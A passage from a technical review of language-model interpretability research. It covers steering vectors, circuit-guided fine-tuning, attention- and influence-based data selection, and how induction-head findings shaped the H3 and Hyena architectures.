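| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
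| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Averaged over this test, GSM8K and a further set of MATH problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues report a corresponding average of 11% for the distilled models, but their detailed results give that number only if QwQ is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones.

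The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most convincing, because the base model is the same and the thinking models score almost equally well. The smallest pairs are less comparable, since R1-Distill-1.5B scores 93.4% and ORZ-1.5B only 58.6%, which leaves the ORZ hybrid much less to recover. A trend in the ORZ results also weakens the conclusion. On both sets of MATH problems, the hybrids recovered more than 80% of the gap for the two smaller models but only 49% to 60% for the two larger ones. The larger models may have learned something that a dozen or so vectors can't reproduce.

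Venhoff and colleagues tested the parts of the hybrid on two ORZ pairs, where the full version recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model, so disturbing the model at the right moment isn't enough. When the hybrid used the trained vectors but chose the category at random, it recovered 20% to 28% of the gap, so the choice of category accounts for most of the improvement.

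### A direction that only the trained model uses

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-Distill version, one of the distilled pairs from the table. They ran both models on the same set of about 300 chains of thought, all written by the distilled model. For each model, they took the average activation about 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracks and subtracted the average activation over the whole set. The resulting two steering vectors, one from each model, were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction).

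Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding its own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. So the base model already had the direction, but only the distilled model had a mechanism that turns it into backtracking. The direction didn't directly promote the word "wait" in the scoring step, so it probably represents something more abstract. Other vectors had much weaker effects, although random noise also produced some extra uses of "wait".

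This does not amount to a hidden ability to backtrack. A reader who senses that a writer is about to change course doesn't necessarily know when to change course in their own work. The base model's activations came from reading text by a model that already backtracked, and base models are trained to predict text. The finding also agrees with the hybrid experiment, which recovered almost nothing for the same pair. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair, counted words instead of correct answers, and found that the direction is often present when no backtracking follows. They treat the direction as one component of the mechanism.

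### A steered teacher and an unsteered student

The steering vectors described so far are not built into the model's weights. In *Steering the Teacher* (October 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues used steering temporarily to produce a permanent change.

They start from self-distillation, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given a problem and writes a solution. The teacher is a frozen copy that is also given a reference solution, and at each token of the student's text it produces its own probabilities for the next one. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which is meant to pass on some of the benefit of having the reference solution. In thinking models, however, this makes the student less accurate. Because the teacher has the answer, its probabilities favour mentioning "the example solution" and double-checking less, and the student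 learns both habits. After ordinary self-distillation, 66.7% of Qwen3-4B's responses cited a solution it had not been given, up from 13.6%, and its average accuracy on three maths contests fell from 59.4% to 52.5%.

Chen and colleagues computed two directions from text the model wrote on 64 separate problems. One separates passages that cite the reference from passages that don't, and the other separates sentences that begin with words like "wait" or "let me check" from ordinary ones. During training they subtracted the reference direction from the teacher's activations and added the checking direction, but they never steered the student. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

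| Model | Before training | Ordinary self-distillation | Random vector in teacher | Steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 63.9 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 |

Steering clearly repairs the damage, and the comparison with a random vector of equal length shows that the direction matters. Prompting the teacher to double-check and not to mention the reference did worse than ordinary self-distillation. There is much less evidence that the method makes the models better than they were at the start. On 90 problems with four attempts each, the smaller Qwen model gave six more correct answers out of 360 than it did before training, and the larger gave three more. Qwen3-4B gained more, reaching 64.2%, after training on a subset chosen because the teacher contributed new ideas. Steering the same model directly, without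 training, barely changed its average, so a vector with little direct effect can still matter when it shapes what another copy learns.

### Is reasoning training mostly elicitation?

The best argument for elicitation is how little the vectors can contain. Suppose W is the matrix that carries the residual stream x into an MLP. Leaving out the rescaling step, adding a vector s gives

W(x + s) = Wx + Ws

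Ws is the same for every problem, so the vector acts like a change to the neurons' thresholds. It can make some neurons easier to activate and others harder, but it can't hold the solution to a particular problem. All the arithmetic and algebra must come from the frozen weights. Even so, a network with different thresholds can combine its neurons in new ways. Sinii and colleagues call it a working assumption that a vector only amplifies existing features, and a good score with the vectors can't prove it.

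The size of the change also limits how much information it can add. At 16 bits per number, the vectors for Llama-3.1-8B take up about 260 kilobytes, enough to store a short novel, so this limit is loose. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too small to hold a course in school maths. They also found that supervised training on worked solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, which fits the hybrid experiment's finding that imitation brings in more from outside the model.

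But a small change can depend on a lot of outside information. The follow-up by Sinii and colleagues used 16 solutions per problem, so one pass through the roughly 40,000 training problems gives the algorithm more than 600,000 right-or-wrong judgments, none of which the base model could have supplied. The successful vectors are the product of that feedback, so they show that a small change is enough to make the base model a good reasoner, but not that it would reason well if simply asked.

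The same objection applies more strongly to the hybrid. Its thinking model processes every token and intervenes exactly where a better model would have written something else. If the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, the disagreement flags the mistake, and 56 may well be the base model's second choice. The vectors are also trained on the thinking model's choices. The control with random vectors rules out the simplest version of this objection, but a fairer test would use a trigger trained only on the base model's activations and its own right and wrong answers. If that trigger recovered a similar share of the gap, the case for elicitation would be much stronger.

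Another kind of evidence needs no vectors. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 87% of the time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when k, the number of attempts, is large. This suggests that training mainly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, though the paper describes the question as still debated. One problem with this evidence is that a large k rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME, a contest that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Checking the reasoning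 as well as the answer would avoid this problem.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A beginner who knows how every chess piece moves has the same "mechanisms" as a grandmaster but doesn't know when to use them. If reinforcement learning teaches a model when to check a result or try another approach, one could reasonably call that a new skill built from old parts. Training can also build on itself, because a model that gets better at moderately hard problems starts to solve some harder ones and earn rewards for those too. After a long run, its answers may be far from anything the base model would produce in a realistic number of attempts.

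These results make it likely that, in models of up to about 14 billion parameters, most of the measured gain from reinforcement learning on maths comes from making better use of what the base model can already do, including starting an answer well and formatting it correctly. The evidence is weaker at 32 billion parameters, where the hybrid recovered only 50% to 60% of the gap on the harder problems, and for distilled models it suggests the opposite. None of these experiments tests much larger models or much longer training. But if a 26-byte change can make a seemingly weak model do well, a low score from an untrained model is poor evidence that it lacks an ability, which matters when the ability is dangerous.

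## Training experiments guided by circuits and data attribution

Researchers can also use a finding to decide which components to train or which examples to train on. Training often raises scores even when the finding is wrong, so these experiments need a control in which the components or examples are chosen at random or by a simpler rule.

### Updating only a located circuit

Most circuit studies examine tasks that a model completes with a single token, like the sentence about Dallas. An incorrect maths solution has hundreds of tokens, and most of them have nothing to do with the error. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) at Northeastern University and Apple therefore began by looking for the token where a solution goes wrong.

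For each problem, the model writes one solution greedily and then samples another, so that one is right and the other wrong. The team feeds the model the start of the sampled solution, adding one token each time, and lets it finish greedily. The pivotal token is the first one that flips the final answer. One problem is about 67 pupils, including 38 girls, six of whom are absent. After "6 girls were absent, but", the model gets the right answer if it continues with "the" and a wrong one if it continues with "no". A simpler method takes the first token where the two solutions differ, but that difference may be only a comma in place of a full stop.

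The next step is to find the components that favour the right token at that point. The team gives a mask value m, between 0 and 1, to every MLP neuron and to the query, key and value parts of the attention heads, which determine where a head looks and what it copies. The mask changes a component's output h to

h′ = m · 2h + (1 − m) · h

A component with m = 1 has twice its normal output, and one with m = 0 stays the same. The team trains only the mask, to minimise

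L = −(logit of the right token − logit of the wrong token) + λ · (sum of all m)

where a logit is a token's score before the softmax. Suppose "the" scores 3.0 and "no" scores 3.4, and doubling one neuron would raise "the" by 0.5. The first term of the loss then falls by 0.5, and including the neuron adds λ. The team tried values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.01, so this neuron would easily earn its place, while a neuron with no effect on the two tokens would drop out.

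The team uses the doubling only to choose components. They then remove it, train the chosen components for 50 steps to widen the gap between the right and wrong tokens, and keep the version that does best on separate validation problems.

The team used GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and has 50 versions of each with different details. They set aside 26 versions of each template for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing. They trained only on templates where the model's accuracy was below 80%. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 2,000 test problems. LoRA means training low-rank adapters, as Sinii and colleagues also did.

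| Model | Before | Circuit only | All components | LoRA | Components in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 | 1.59% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 | 0.25% |

The largest gain from updating only the circuit is 11.4 points, for Gemma-2-2B. The paper describes this as changing "as little as 1.59%" of components, but 1.59% is the largest share among the four models.

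Restricting the update to the circuit added little or nothing to accuracy. In the column for all components, the team used the same pivotal tokens and objective but no mask, and the average gain was 7.5 points, compared with 7.2 with the mask. The two scores never differ by more than 1.2 points, which is about the variation between runs. The choice of token mattered much more. When the team used the first differing token instead of the pivotal one, the average gain was only 3.2 points with the mask and 4.8 without it.

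Narrowing the update with the mask did more to preserve other abilities when training used the cruder data, where it limited Gemma-2-9B's loss on the trivia test to 0.4 points instead of 4.0. With the pivotal tokens, scores on three general tests of knowledge and truthfulness changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points, with or without the mask.

LoRA gained 6.8 points on average and did better than the circuit update on two of the four models. The comparison isn't very well controlled, because LoRA was trained on a different, somewhat larger set of problems, and its results depended heavily on the learning rate. The table shows its results at the best of eight rates. At the highest rate, OLMo-2-7B fell to 44.2%.

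The percentages also understate how much of the model the circuits include, because they count each neuron and each part of a head as one component, and neurons are far more numerous and much smaller. In Gemma-2-2B, the mask selected about 180 of the 208 query heads. Including the keys, values and neurons, the selected components hold roughly 8% of the model's weights. In Gemma-2-9B, the number of selected neurons averaged 649 with a standard deviation of 449, so the method doesn't seem to find one well-defined circuit each time. Prakash and colleagues don't report a control that trains a random selection with the same number of heads and neurons, which would show whether the choice of components matters.

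The test reuses every training template with different details, so it isn't out-of-distribution. The models learned to avoid certain mistakes on familiar problems. On the science and maths part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the circuit updates raised scores by at most 0.8 points.

### Heads that help on one test and hurt on another

A circuit analysis may also find components that help on some tests and hurt on others. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before and after reasoning training and identified attention heads that were active only afterwards. Switching off 5 to 10 of these "reasoning heads" in the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model lowered its scores on all four tests. Doing the same in the 7-billion-parameter version raised its score on the 2024 AIME contest from 40.0% to 53.3% but lowered its score on the easier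 AMC contest from 81.9% to 78.3%. Switching off heads from a circuit for trivia questions also raised the AIME score, to 50.0%.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues took attention heads that appeared during reinforcement learning and changed their strength in the original model. Multiplying the heads' output by 1.3 raised accuracy on MATH from 56% to 60%, but halving it raised accuracy to 63%. Halving also cut the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%, though the contest has only 30 problems, so this was a drop from four correct answers to one and the exact numbers mean little. If strengthening and weakening the same heads can both improve a score, a developer who finds them in a circuit still can't tell which change to make.

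### Choosing pretraining text by what retrieval heads contribute

Findings about attention heads can also guide the choice of training data. In *AttentionInfluence*, Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance Seed used a 1.3-billion-parameter model to choose pretraining text for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The team started with retrieval heads, which copy relevant content from earlier in the text. To find them, they wrote 800 artificial lookup tasks. Each task contains a list of random 32-character keys paired with sentences, and the model has to reproduce the sentence that belongs to one key. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that received the head's strongest attention as the model copied them. The team masked the 5% of heads with the highest scores by spreading their attention evenly over all the tokens.

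Masking these heads makes some texts much harder to predict than others. With "loss" for the average prediction error per token, each text's score is

(masked loss − normal loss) / normal loss

Suppose a maths text keeps referring back to earlier definitions, and masking raises its loss from 1.5 to 1.8. Its score is the increase divided by the original loss, or 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.20. A text that mostly lists unrelated formulas, and whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1, scores only 0.05. Hua and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of intensive reasoning. They compare scores only within a domain, such as maths or code, because normal losses differ so much between domains.

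They scored the documents in SmolLM-Corpus, 241 billion tokens that its creators had already filtered for educational value, and selected the top 20%. These documents tend to be long, so they contain 73 billion tokens, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the corpus alone and another on the corpus plus a second copy of the selected text, each for a trillion tokens. If the second mixture simply combined the two, the second model trained on the selected text about 6.4 times and on everything else about 3.2 times, while the first trained on the whole corpus about 4.1 times.

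| Test | Corpus alone | With selected text added |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 50.05 | 51.48 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.36 | 22.03 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 21.00 | 23.73 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 9.00 | 10.80 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.02 | 26.55 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70.24 | 68.03 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 48.00 | 46.60 |
| Average of all tests | 44.51 | 45.26 |

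The average rose by 0.75 points. Scores improved on 13 of 19 tests and fell on 6, and most of the larger gains were in maths, programming and exam questions. The GSM8K gain is about 36 problems out of 1,319, or 1.7 standard errors. Each mixture was used for only one training run. The advantage was larger, at 1.25 points, before the final phase of training. Hua and colleagues suggest that it shrank because both models had by then learned nearly all they could from the corpus. When a 7-billion-parameter model chose the text in a further run, the average rose slightly more, to 45.57.

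The paper reports no model trained with an equally large subset chosen at random or by a classifier. A random subset would probably have given a score close to the baseline, because adding a second copy of a random 30% of the corpus barely changes its make-up. A classifier's subset would have been a more demanding comparison. Hua and colleagues compared their selection with that of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which looks for educational text, only by having GPT-4o judge samples of 200 documents. In web pages about maths, GPT-4o found reasoning in 88% of the documents chosen with retrieval heads and 52% of those chosen by the classifier. But in the educational web text that makes up about four fifths of the corpus, the classifier's choices did slightly better, at 52% against 49%.

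Length is another possible explanation. The maths documents chosen with retrieval heads were more than twice as long as the classifier's, so they had more earlier text to copy from. A subset of long documents from the same domains might have helped just as much. Hua and colleagues tested whether the heads matter to the small scoring model. Masking them cut its GSM8K score from 18.2% to 0.7%, while masking random other heads cut it only to 12.7%. To show that the heads also matter for choosing data, they would have to score the corpus with random heads masked and train a third model on the documents selected that way.

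### The same score for a thousand worked solutions

In *AIR*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the score to fine-tuning, which needs far less data. They masked the top 5% of retrieval heads in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and used the masked model to choose 1,000 of 59,000 problems with worked solutions. They then fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these examples.

They compared this selection with random examples and with s1K, 1,000 examples that an earlier project chose, partly by hand, from the same pool for quality, difficulty and variety. The solutions came from either Google's Gemini or DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on two AIME contests, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

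| 1,000 training examples | Gemini solutions | R1 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.9 | 60.0 |
| Curated (s1K) | 56.5 | 65.4 |
| Chosen by score | 54.8 | 67.1 |
| Curated, with extra weight on high-scoring steps | not tested | 70.3 |

Automatic selection by score clearly beat random selection with both the Gemini and the R1 solutions. It did worse than the curated set when the model trained on Gemini solutions, but better when it trained on R1 solutions to the same problems. The team had computed all the scores from the Gemini solutions, since producing R1 solutions for the whole pool would have cost too much. The method therefore beat the curated set only on solutions it hadn't scored, which suggests that the score is better at finding useful problems than useful solutions.

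The last row uses the score differently. For each step of a solution, Liu and colleagues average the increase in loss that masking causes:

step score = (1 / number of tokens) · Σ (masked loss − normal loss)

They give the top 20% of steps double weight in training, then rescale all the weights to keep the total weight constant. If all steps are equally long, the high-scoring steps get a weight of 1.67 and the others get 0.83.

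Here the team included the right kind of control, doubling the weight of random steps. This averaged 70.8% on three of the tests, against 70.6% for the unweighted curated set, so uneven weighting alone doesn't help. Doubling the weight of the steps where the model was least certain of its next token gave 73.8%, and choosing the steps by retrieval heads gave 76.0%. A simple measure of uncertainty, which requires no theory about attention heads, therefore gives more than half of the gain. The remaining advantage of retrieval heads is one problem on AIME, nine on MATH-500 and three on GPQA-Diamond, with one greedy answer to each. Liu and colleagues also report that 20% and double weight were the best settings on these same tests, which probably inflates the result a little.

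### Choosing problems by how attention concentrates

These two studies identified retrieval heads using a lookup task. *CircuitSeer* (2025) instead selects heads by their effect on maths. The team took 300 difficult examples and disabled one head at a time in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model by making the head spread its attention evenly. They kept the 5% of heads that raised the loss most when disabled.

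Scoring requires only the text of a problem, without its solution. The attention that token k receives, averaged over the set H of selected heads, is

α_k = (1/|H|) · Σ_h Σ_j A_h(j, k)

where A_h(j, k) is the attention that token j pays to token k in head h. The problem's score is the variance of these values over its n tokens:

S = (1/n) · Σ_k (α_k − mean of α)²

The formula here follows the paper's verbal description, because the printed formula sums the attention each token gives instead of what it receives, which would make every score zero. S is 0 when three tokens receive equal attention, with values (1, 1, 1), and 0.98 when one receives most of it, with values (2.4, 0.3, 0.3). The idea is that heads concentrate on a few key facts when a problem has several steps. The team then draws examples at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, until it has a tenth of a 196,000-example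 dataset.

The score can increase with a problem's length even if the problem is no harder. The attention each token gives sums to 1, so the mean of α is always 1. Language models often put much of their attention on the first token. If every token gives it a share s of its attention, the first token receives about s·n in total and adds about s²·n to the score. With s = 0.5, it adds about 12.5 for a 50-token problem and 50 for a 200-token one. This effect may explain why the highest-scoring examples were longer, averaging 3,393 words compared with 2,551 for random ones. A random sample with the same lengths would test this explanation.

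The table gives average accuracy in per cent on nine maths tests.

| Model | Random tenth | Tenth chosen by score | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.2 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 57.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.1 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.5 | 12.7 | 25.6 |

The selected tenth beat a random tenth by 1.2 to 3.3 points. On average, it also beat the study's other selection rules, which included choosing examples by largest training loss, by an equal mix of topics and by a language model's ratings. The claim that a tenth of the data is better than all of it depends on the first row. In the third row, training on all the data left the model far below the 14.7% it scored before training, so something probably went wrong with that run. Even in the first row, training on all the data scored higher on both AIME contests, by 48.1% to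 37.5% in 2024 and by 35.6% to 31.5% in 2025. It scored lower mainly on two sets of Chinese exam questions where a random tenth also beat it.

Using all heads instead of the selected ones lowered the first model's average from 64.5% to 60.0%, so the choice of heads seems to matter. A comparison with random heads would be more informative, but the scores reported for it on all nine tests are identical to those for randomly chosen *data* in the main results. This is almost certainly a mistake in the table, so the random-heads comparison can't count as a separate experiment.

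### Influence functions for maths and code

With retrieval heads or attention patterns, researchers have to guess in advance which mechanism matters. An influence function requires no such guess, because it starts from the behaviour that someone wants to improve. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, took as their target the average log-probability that a model gives to n correct answers:

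f(θ) = (1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, xᵢ is a problem and yᵢ is its correct answer. The influence of a training example is −qᵀ H⁻¹ g, where q is the gradient of f, g is the gradient of the training loss on the example, and H again describes the curvature of the training error. This is Dai and colleagues' formula without the factor 1/N and with the sign reversed. The sign changes because the score measures the effect of giving an example more weight instead of leaving it out. In a model with one parameter, suppose q is 2, H is 4 and g is −1. The influence is then −2 · ¼ · (−1) = 0.5, so giving the example 0.1 more weight should raise f by about 0.05. For real models, Kou and colleagues used Grosse and colleagues' method of approximating H, and they included only the MLP parameters.

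They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 maths and code problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then grouped the influence scores by difficulty. Hard maths problems had the most influence on correct answers in maths, and they helped more with code than easy maths problems did. For code, easy programming problems had the most influence. The team then used a larger collection to replace easy maths problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, rather than picking individual examples by their scores, and trained again on the same number of examples. They also tried the opposite replacement. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

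| Model | Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| | Hard maths, easy code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| | Easy maths, hard code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B | Original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| | Hard maths, easy code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| | Easy maths, hard code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

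The smaller model's AIME 2024 score doubled, but only from three correct answers to six. The opposite replacement is a useful control because it also adds new examples, and it improved the smaller model's score on both AIME contests. On the larger model, the two replacements tied on AIME 2025, each ten points above the original data. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new examples rather than their difficulty. On MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, which have more problems, the recommended mixture beat its opposite in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 5.3 points. The difficulty rule probably helps, but much less than the doubled score suggests. Other researchers had already recommended hard maths problems without using influence functions, so the advice about easy programming problems is more original.

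Kou and colleagues also removed individual sentences from the training examples and recalculated their influence. Passages exploring another approach after the correct answer had a positive influence, although other researchers had dismissed them as overthinking. When the team cut these passages from the data and trained again, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH-500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. This is stronger evidence than the influence scores alone, though a fairer test would have compared this drop with the effect of cutting equally long passages of another kind. The result is compatible with the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, in which suppressing reflection helped a model finish within a token limit, because a passage can be useful for learning and still waste tokens during a test.

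### What separates the two kinds of score

AttentionInfluence and AIR both measure how much a small model's predictions on a text depend on certain attention heads. This takes two forward passes per text, one with the heads masked and one without, and the scores can be reused for any later training. But a high score only predicts better reasoning if retrieval in the small model is related to what the larger model being trained still needs to learn. The most important control is to repeat the procedure with an equal number of randomly chosen heads. A comparison with random texts of the same length and domain is also necessary, because longer texts give the heads more to copy.

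An influence score is specific to the target behaviour and the model. It requires a set of correct answers and the gradient of every training example. A suitable control is a similarity measure that takes little compute, such as shared vocabulary or similar activations, because curvature estimates are unnecessary if the method only finds training problems that resemble the test. The correct answers should also come from problems outside the test. Kou and colleagues took theirs from the benchmarks on which they later reported results. This probably did little harm because they drew only a broad rule about difficulty from the scores, but using the scores to select individual examples could amount to fitting the test.

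Even with good controls, only the scores based on heads can support a claim about mechanisms. If scores based on retrieval heads did much better than scores based on random heads, that would be evidence that retrieval heads matter for learning to reason.

### Cheaper attribution in 2026

The computation and storage that influence functions require have been a major obstacle to using them. Each training example's gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so a single gradient takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Developers need these gradients again for each new question about the model's behaviour, so they must either store them or recompute them.

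Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress each example's gradient by keeping only the directions along which gradients vary most, after adjusting for curvature. They store only the sign of each remaining number, along with a shared scale for each part of the network. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this shrinks an example's gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes and takes a quarter of a second on one NVIDIA B200 processor. At that speed, processing the 17,000 examples in Kou and colleagues' dataset would take about 70 minutes. The compressed gradients would need 2 gigabytes of storage instead of roughly a petabyte, plus several hundred gigabytes for matrices that all the examples share. A billion pretraining documents would still take one processor almost eight years, though developers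 can divide the work among many processors.

Heo and colleagues tested their compressed scores by retraining GPT-2, a small model, on different subsets of its data. The scores predicted the results better than rival methods that used 16 times as much storage. Retraining models with 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so for those they measured how closely the compressed scores agreed with uncompressed ones. These comparisons show that compression loses little, but not that the uncompressed scores predict the effects of retraining a large model.

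Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, avoid computing most of the gradients. They compute influence scores for a few hundred or more examples and train an encoder, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers, to reproduce the resulting ranking. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the target, an encoder with 68 million parameters was 35 times as fast as a leading gradient method. To make this work, they leave out H, so the encoder predicts how similar two gradients are rather than the full influence.

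Neither study trains a model on the selected data to see whether it reasons better, and the evidence for influence-based selection is mixed. Ivison and colleagues found that selecting examples by the similarity of their activations beat influence-based selection at larger scales. Kachler and colleagues cite this result and therefore concentrated on other uses, including finding toxic training examples. With 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 conversations, their encoder was almost as accurate as the best gradient method and took about 6 minutes, including training, compared with 80 for the gradient method. Its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, so it would need retraining before it could search an unfamiliar dataset for toxic conversations or useful maths problems.

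## Case histories: new architectures from circuit findings, and one model editing another

A finding about a circuit can also influence the design of a model before anyone trains it. In the best-known case, research on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, contributed to two architectures, H3 and Hyena, in 2022 and 2023. In a case from November 2026, one language model studied a second model's activations and rewrote some of that second model's weights without gradient training.

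### Induction heads

If "Mr Dursley" appears in a story and "Mr Durs" comes later, most language models will finish the name, even if it wasn't in their training data. Elhage and colleagues described the circuit behind this in 2021, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it in larger models.

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text contains token A, then B, and later A again. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the activation at B records that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head attends to the position that followed the first A, which holds B, and makes B more likely as the next token.

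Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a short period of training in which models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing the heads removed much of that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

### What H3 took from the circuit

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model avoids this by carrying a summary of fixed size from one token to the next:

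s_t = A s_{t−1} + B x_t,  y_t = C s_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, s_t is the summary and y_t is the output. In 2022 such models were worse than transformers at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks to investigate why (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). In the induction task, a special token appears in the middle of a random sequence and again at the end, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer "2".

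The table gives the percentage accuracy of two-layer models on these tasks and the perplexity of 125-million-parameter models on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. S4D and GSS are earlier state space models.

| Layer type | Induction | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
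| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

The older models had trouble remembering a particular earlier token and comparing tokens across the sequence. H3 has a part for each. Like attention, it computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token. One small state space model shifts the keys along by one position, a multiplication pairs each shifted key with the current value, and a second state space model adds up the pairs. Multiplying by the query then retrieves the matching value. Leaving out the learned decay, a single channel computes

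y_t = q_t · Σ k_{i−1} v_i

where i runs over the tokens so far. In the example, a channel that responds to "a" has k = 1 at the first "a" and 0 at the other letters. The shifted key is therefore 1 only at "2", so the sum stores "2", and the query at the final "a" brings it out. The shift from k_i to k_{i−1} does the job of the earlier head in the induction circuit.

H3 closed almost 90% of the perplexity gap between GSS and the transformer. A version of H3 with two attention layers did better than the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. But GSS with two attention layers reached 19.8, even though GSS without them failed the induction task almost completely. Two attention layers can probably do most of the recall for the whole network, so it matters much less whether the other layers can do it too. The tests also ranked the two older models in the wrong order, since S4D did better than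 GSS on both tasks but worse at predicting real text.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, such as H3. This is partly right. Fu and colleagues based their sketch of how attention solves associative recall on the circuit that Olsson and colleagues described, and the circuit work gave them a reason to think that this ability mattered for language. But associative recall had been a standard test of neural networks' memory since at least 2014, and the form of the H3 layer came largely from linear attention, which drops the softmax and needs less compute. Interpretability helped to diagnose the problem and provided part of the solution, but nobody can say whether the same team would have found the layer without it.

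Its contribution to Hyena was less direct. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) replaced H3's state space models with long convolutions, which compute weighted sums over the whole text, and kept the multiplications. They tested candidate designs on recall tasks with up to 131,000 tokens. The resulting model matched a transformer at language modelling with 20% less training compute at a length of about 2,000 tokens. They credit research on transformer mechanisms as an inspiration, but the design uses no circuits beyond those already used in H3.

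### Recall tests since 2023

The success on artificial tasks was misleading. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) compared 17 language models and found that attention still beat the family of architectures that includes H3 and Hyena by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. About 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a model from the other family with 1.4 billion.

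The old test required models to recall one item at the end of a short sequence with a tiny vocabulary. Real text requires many lookups at unpredictable places, and a fixed-size summary can hold only a limited number of pairs. The team therefore designed a harder test, multi-query associative recall, with many lookups per sequence. They arrived at it by analysing prediction errors on real text, which is a study of behaviour rather than circuits.

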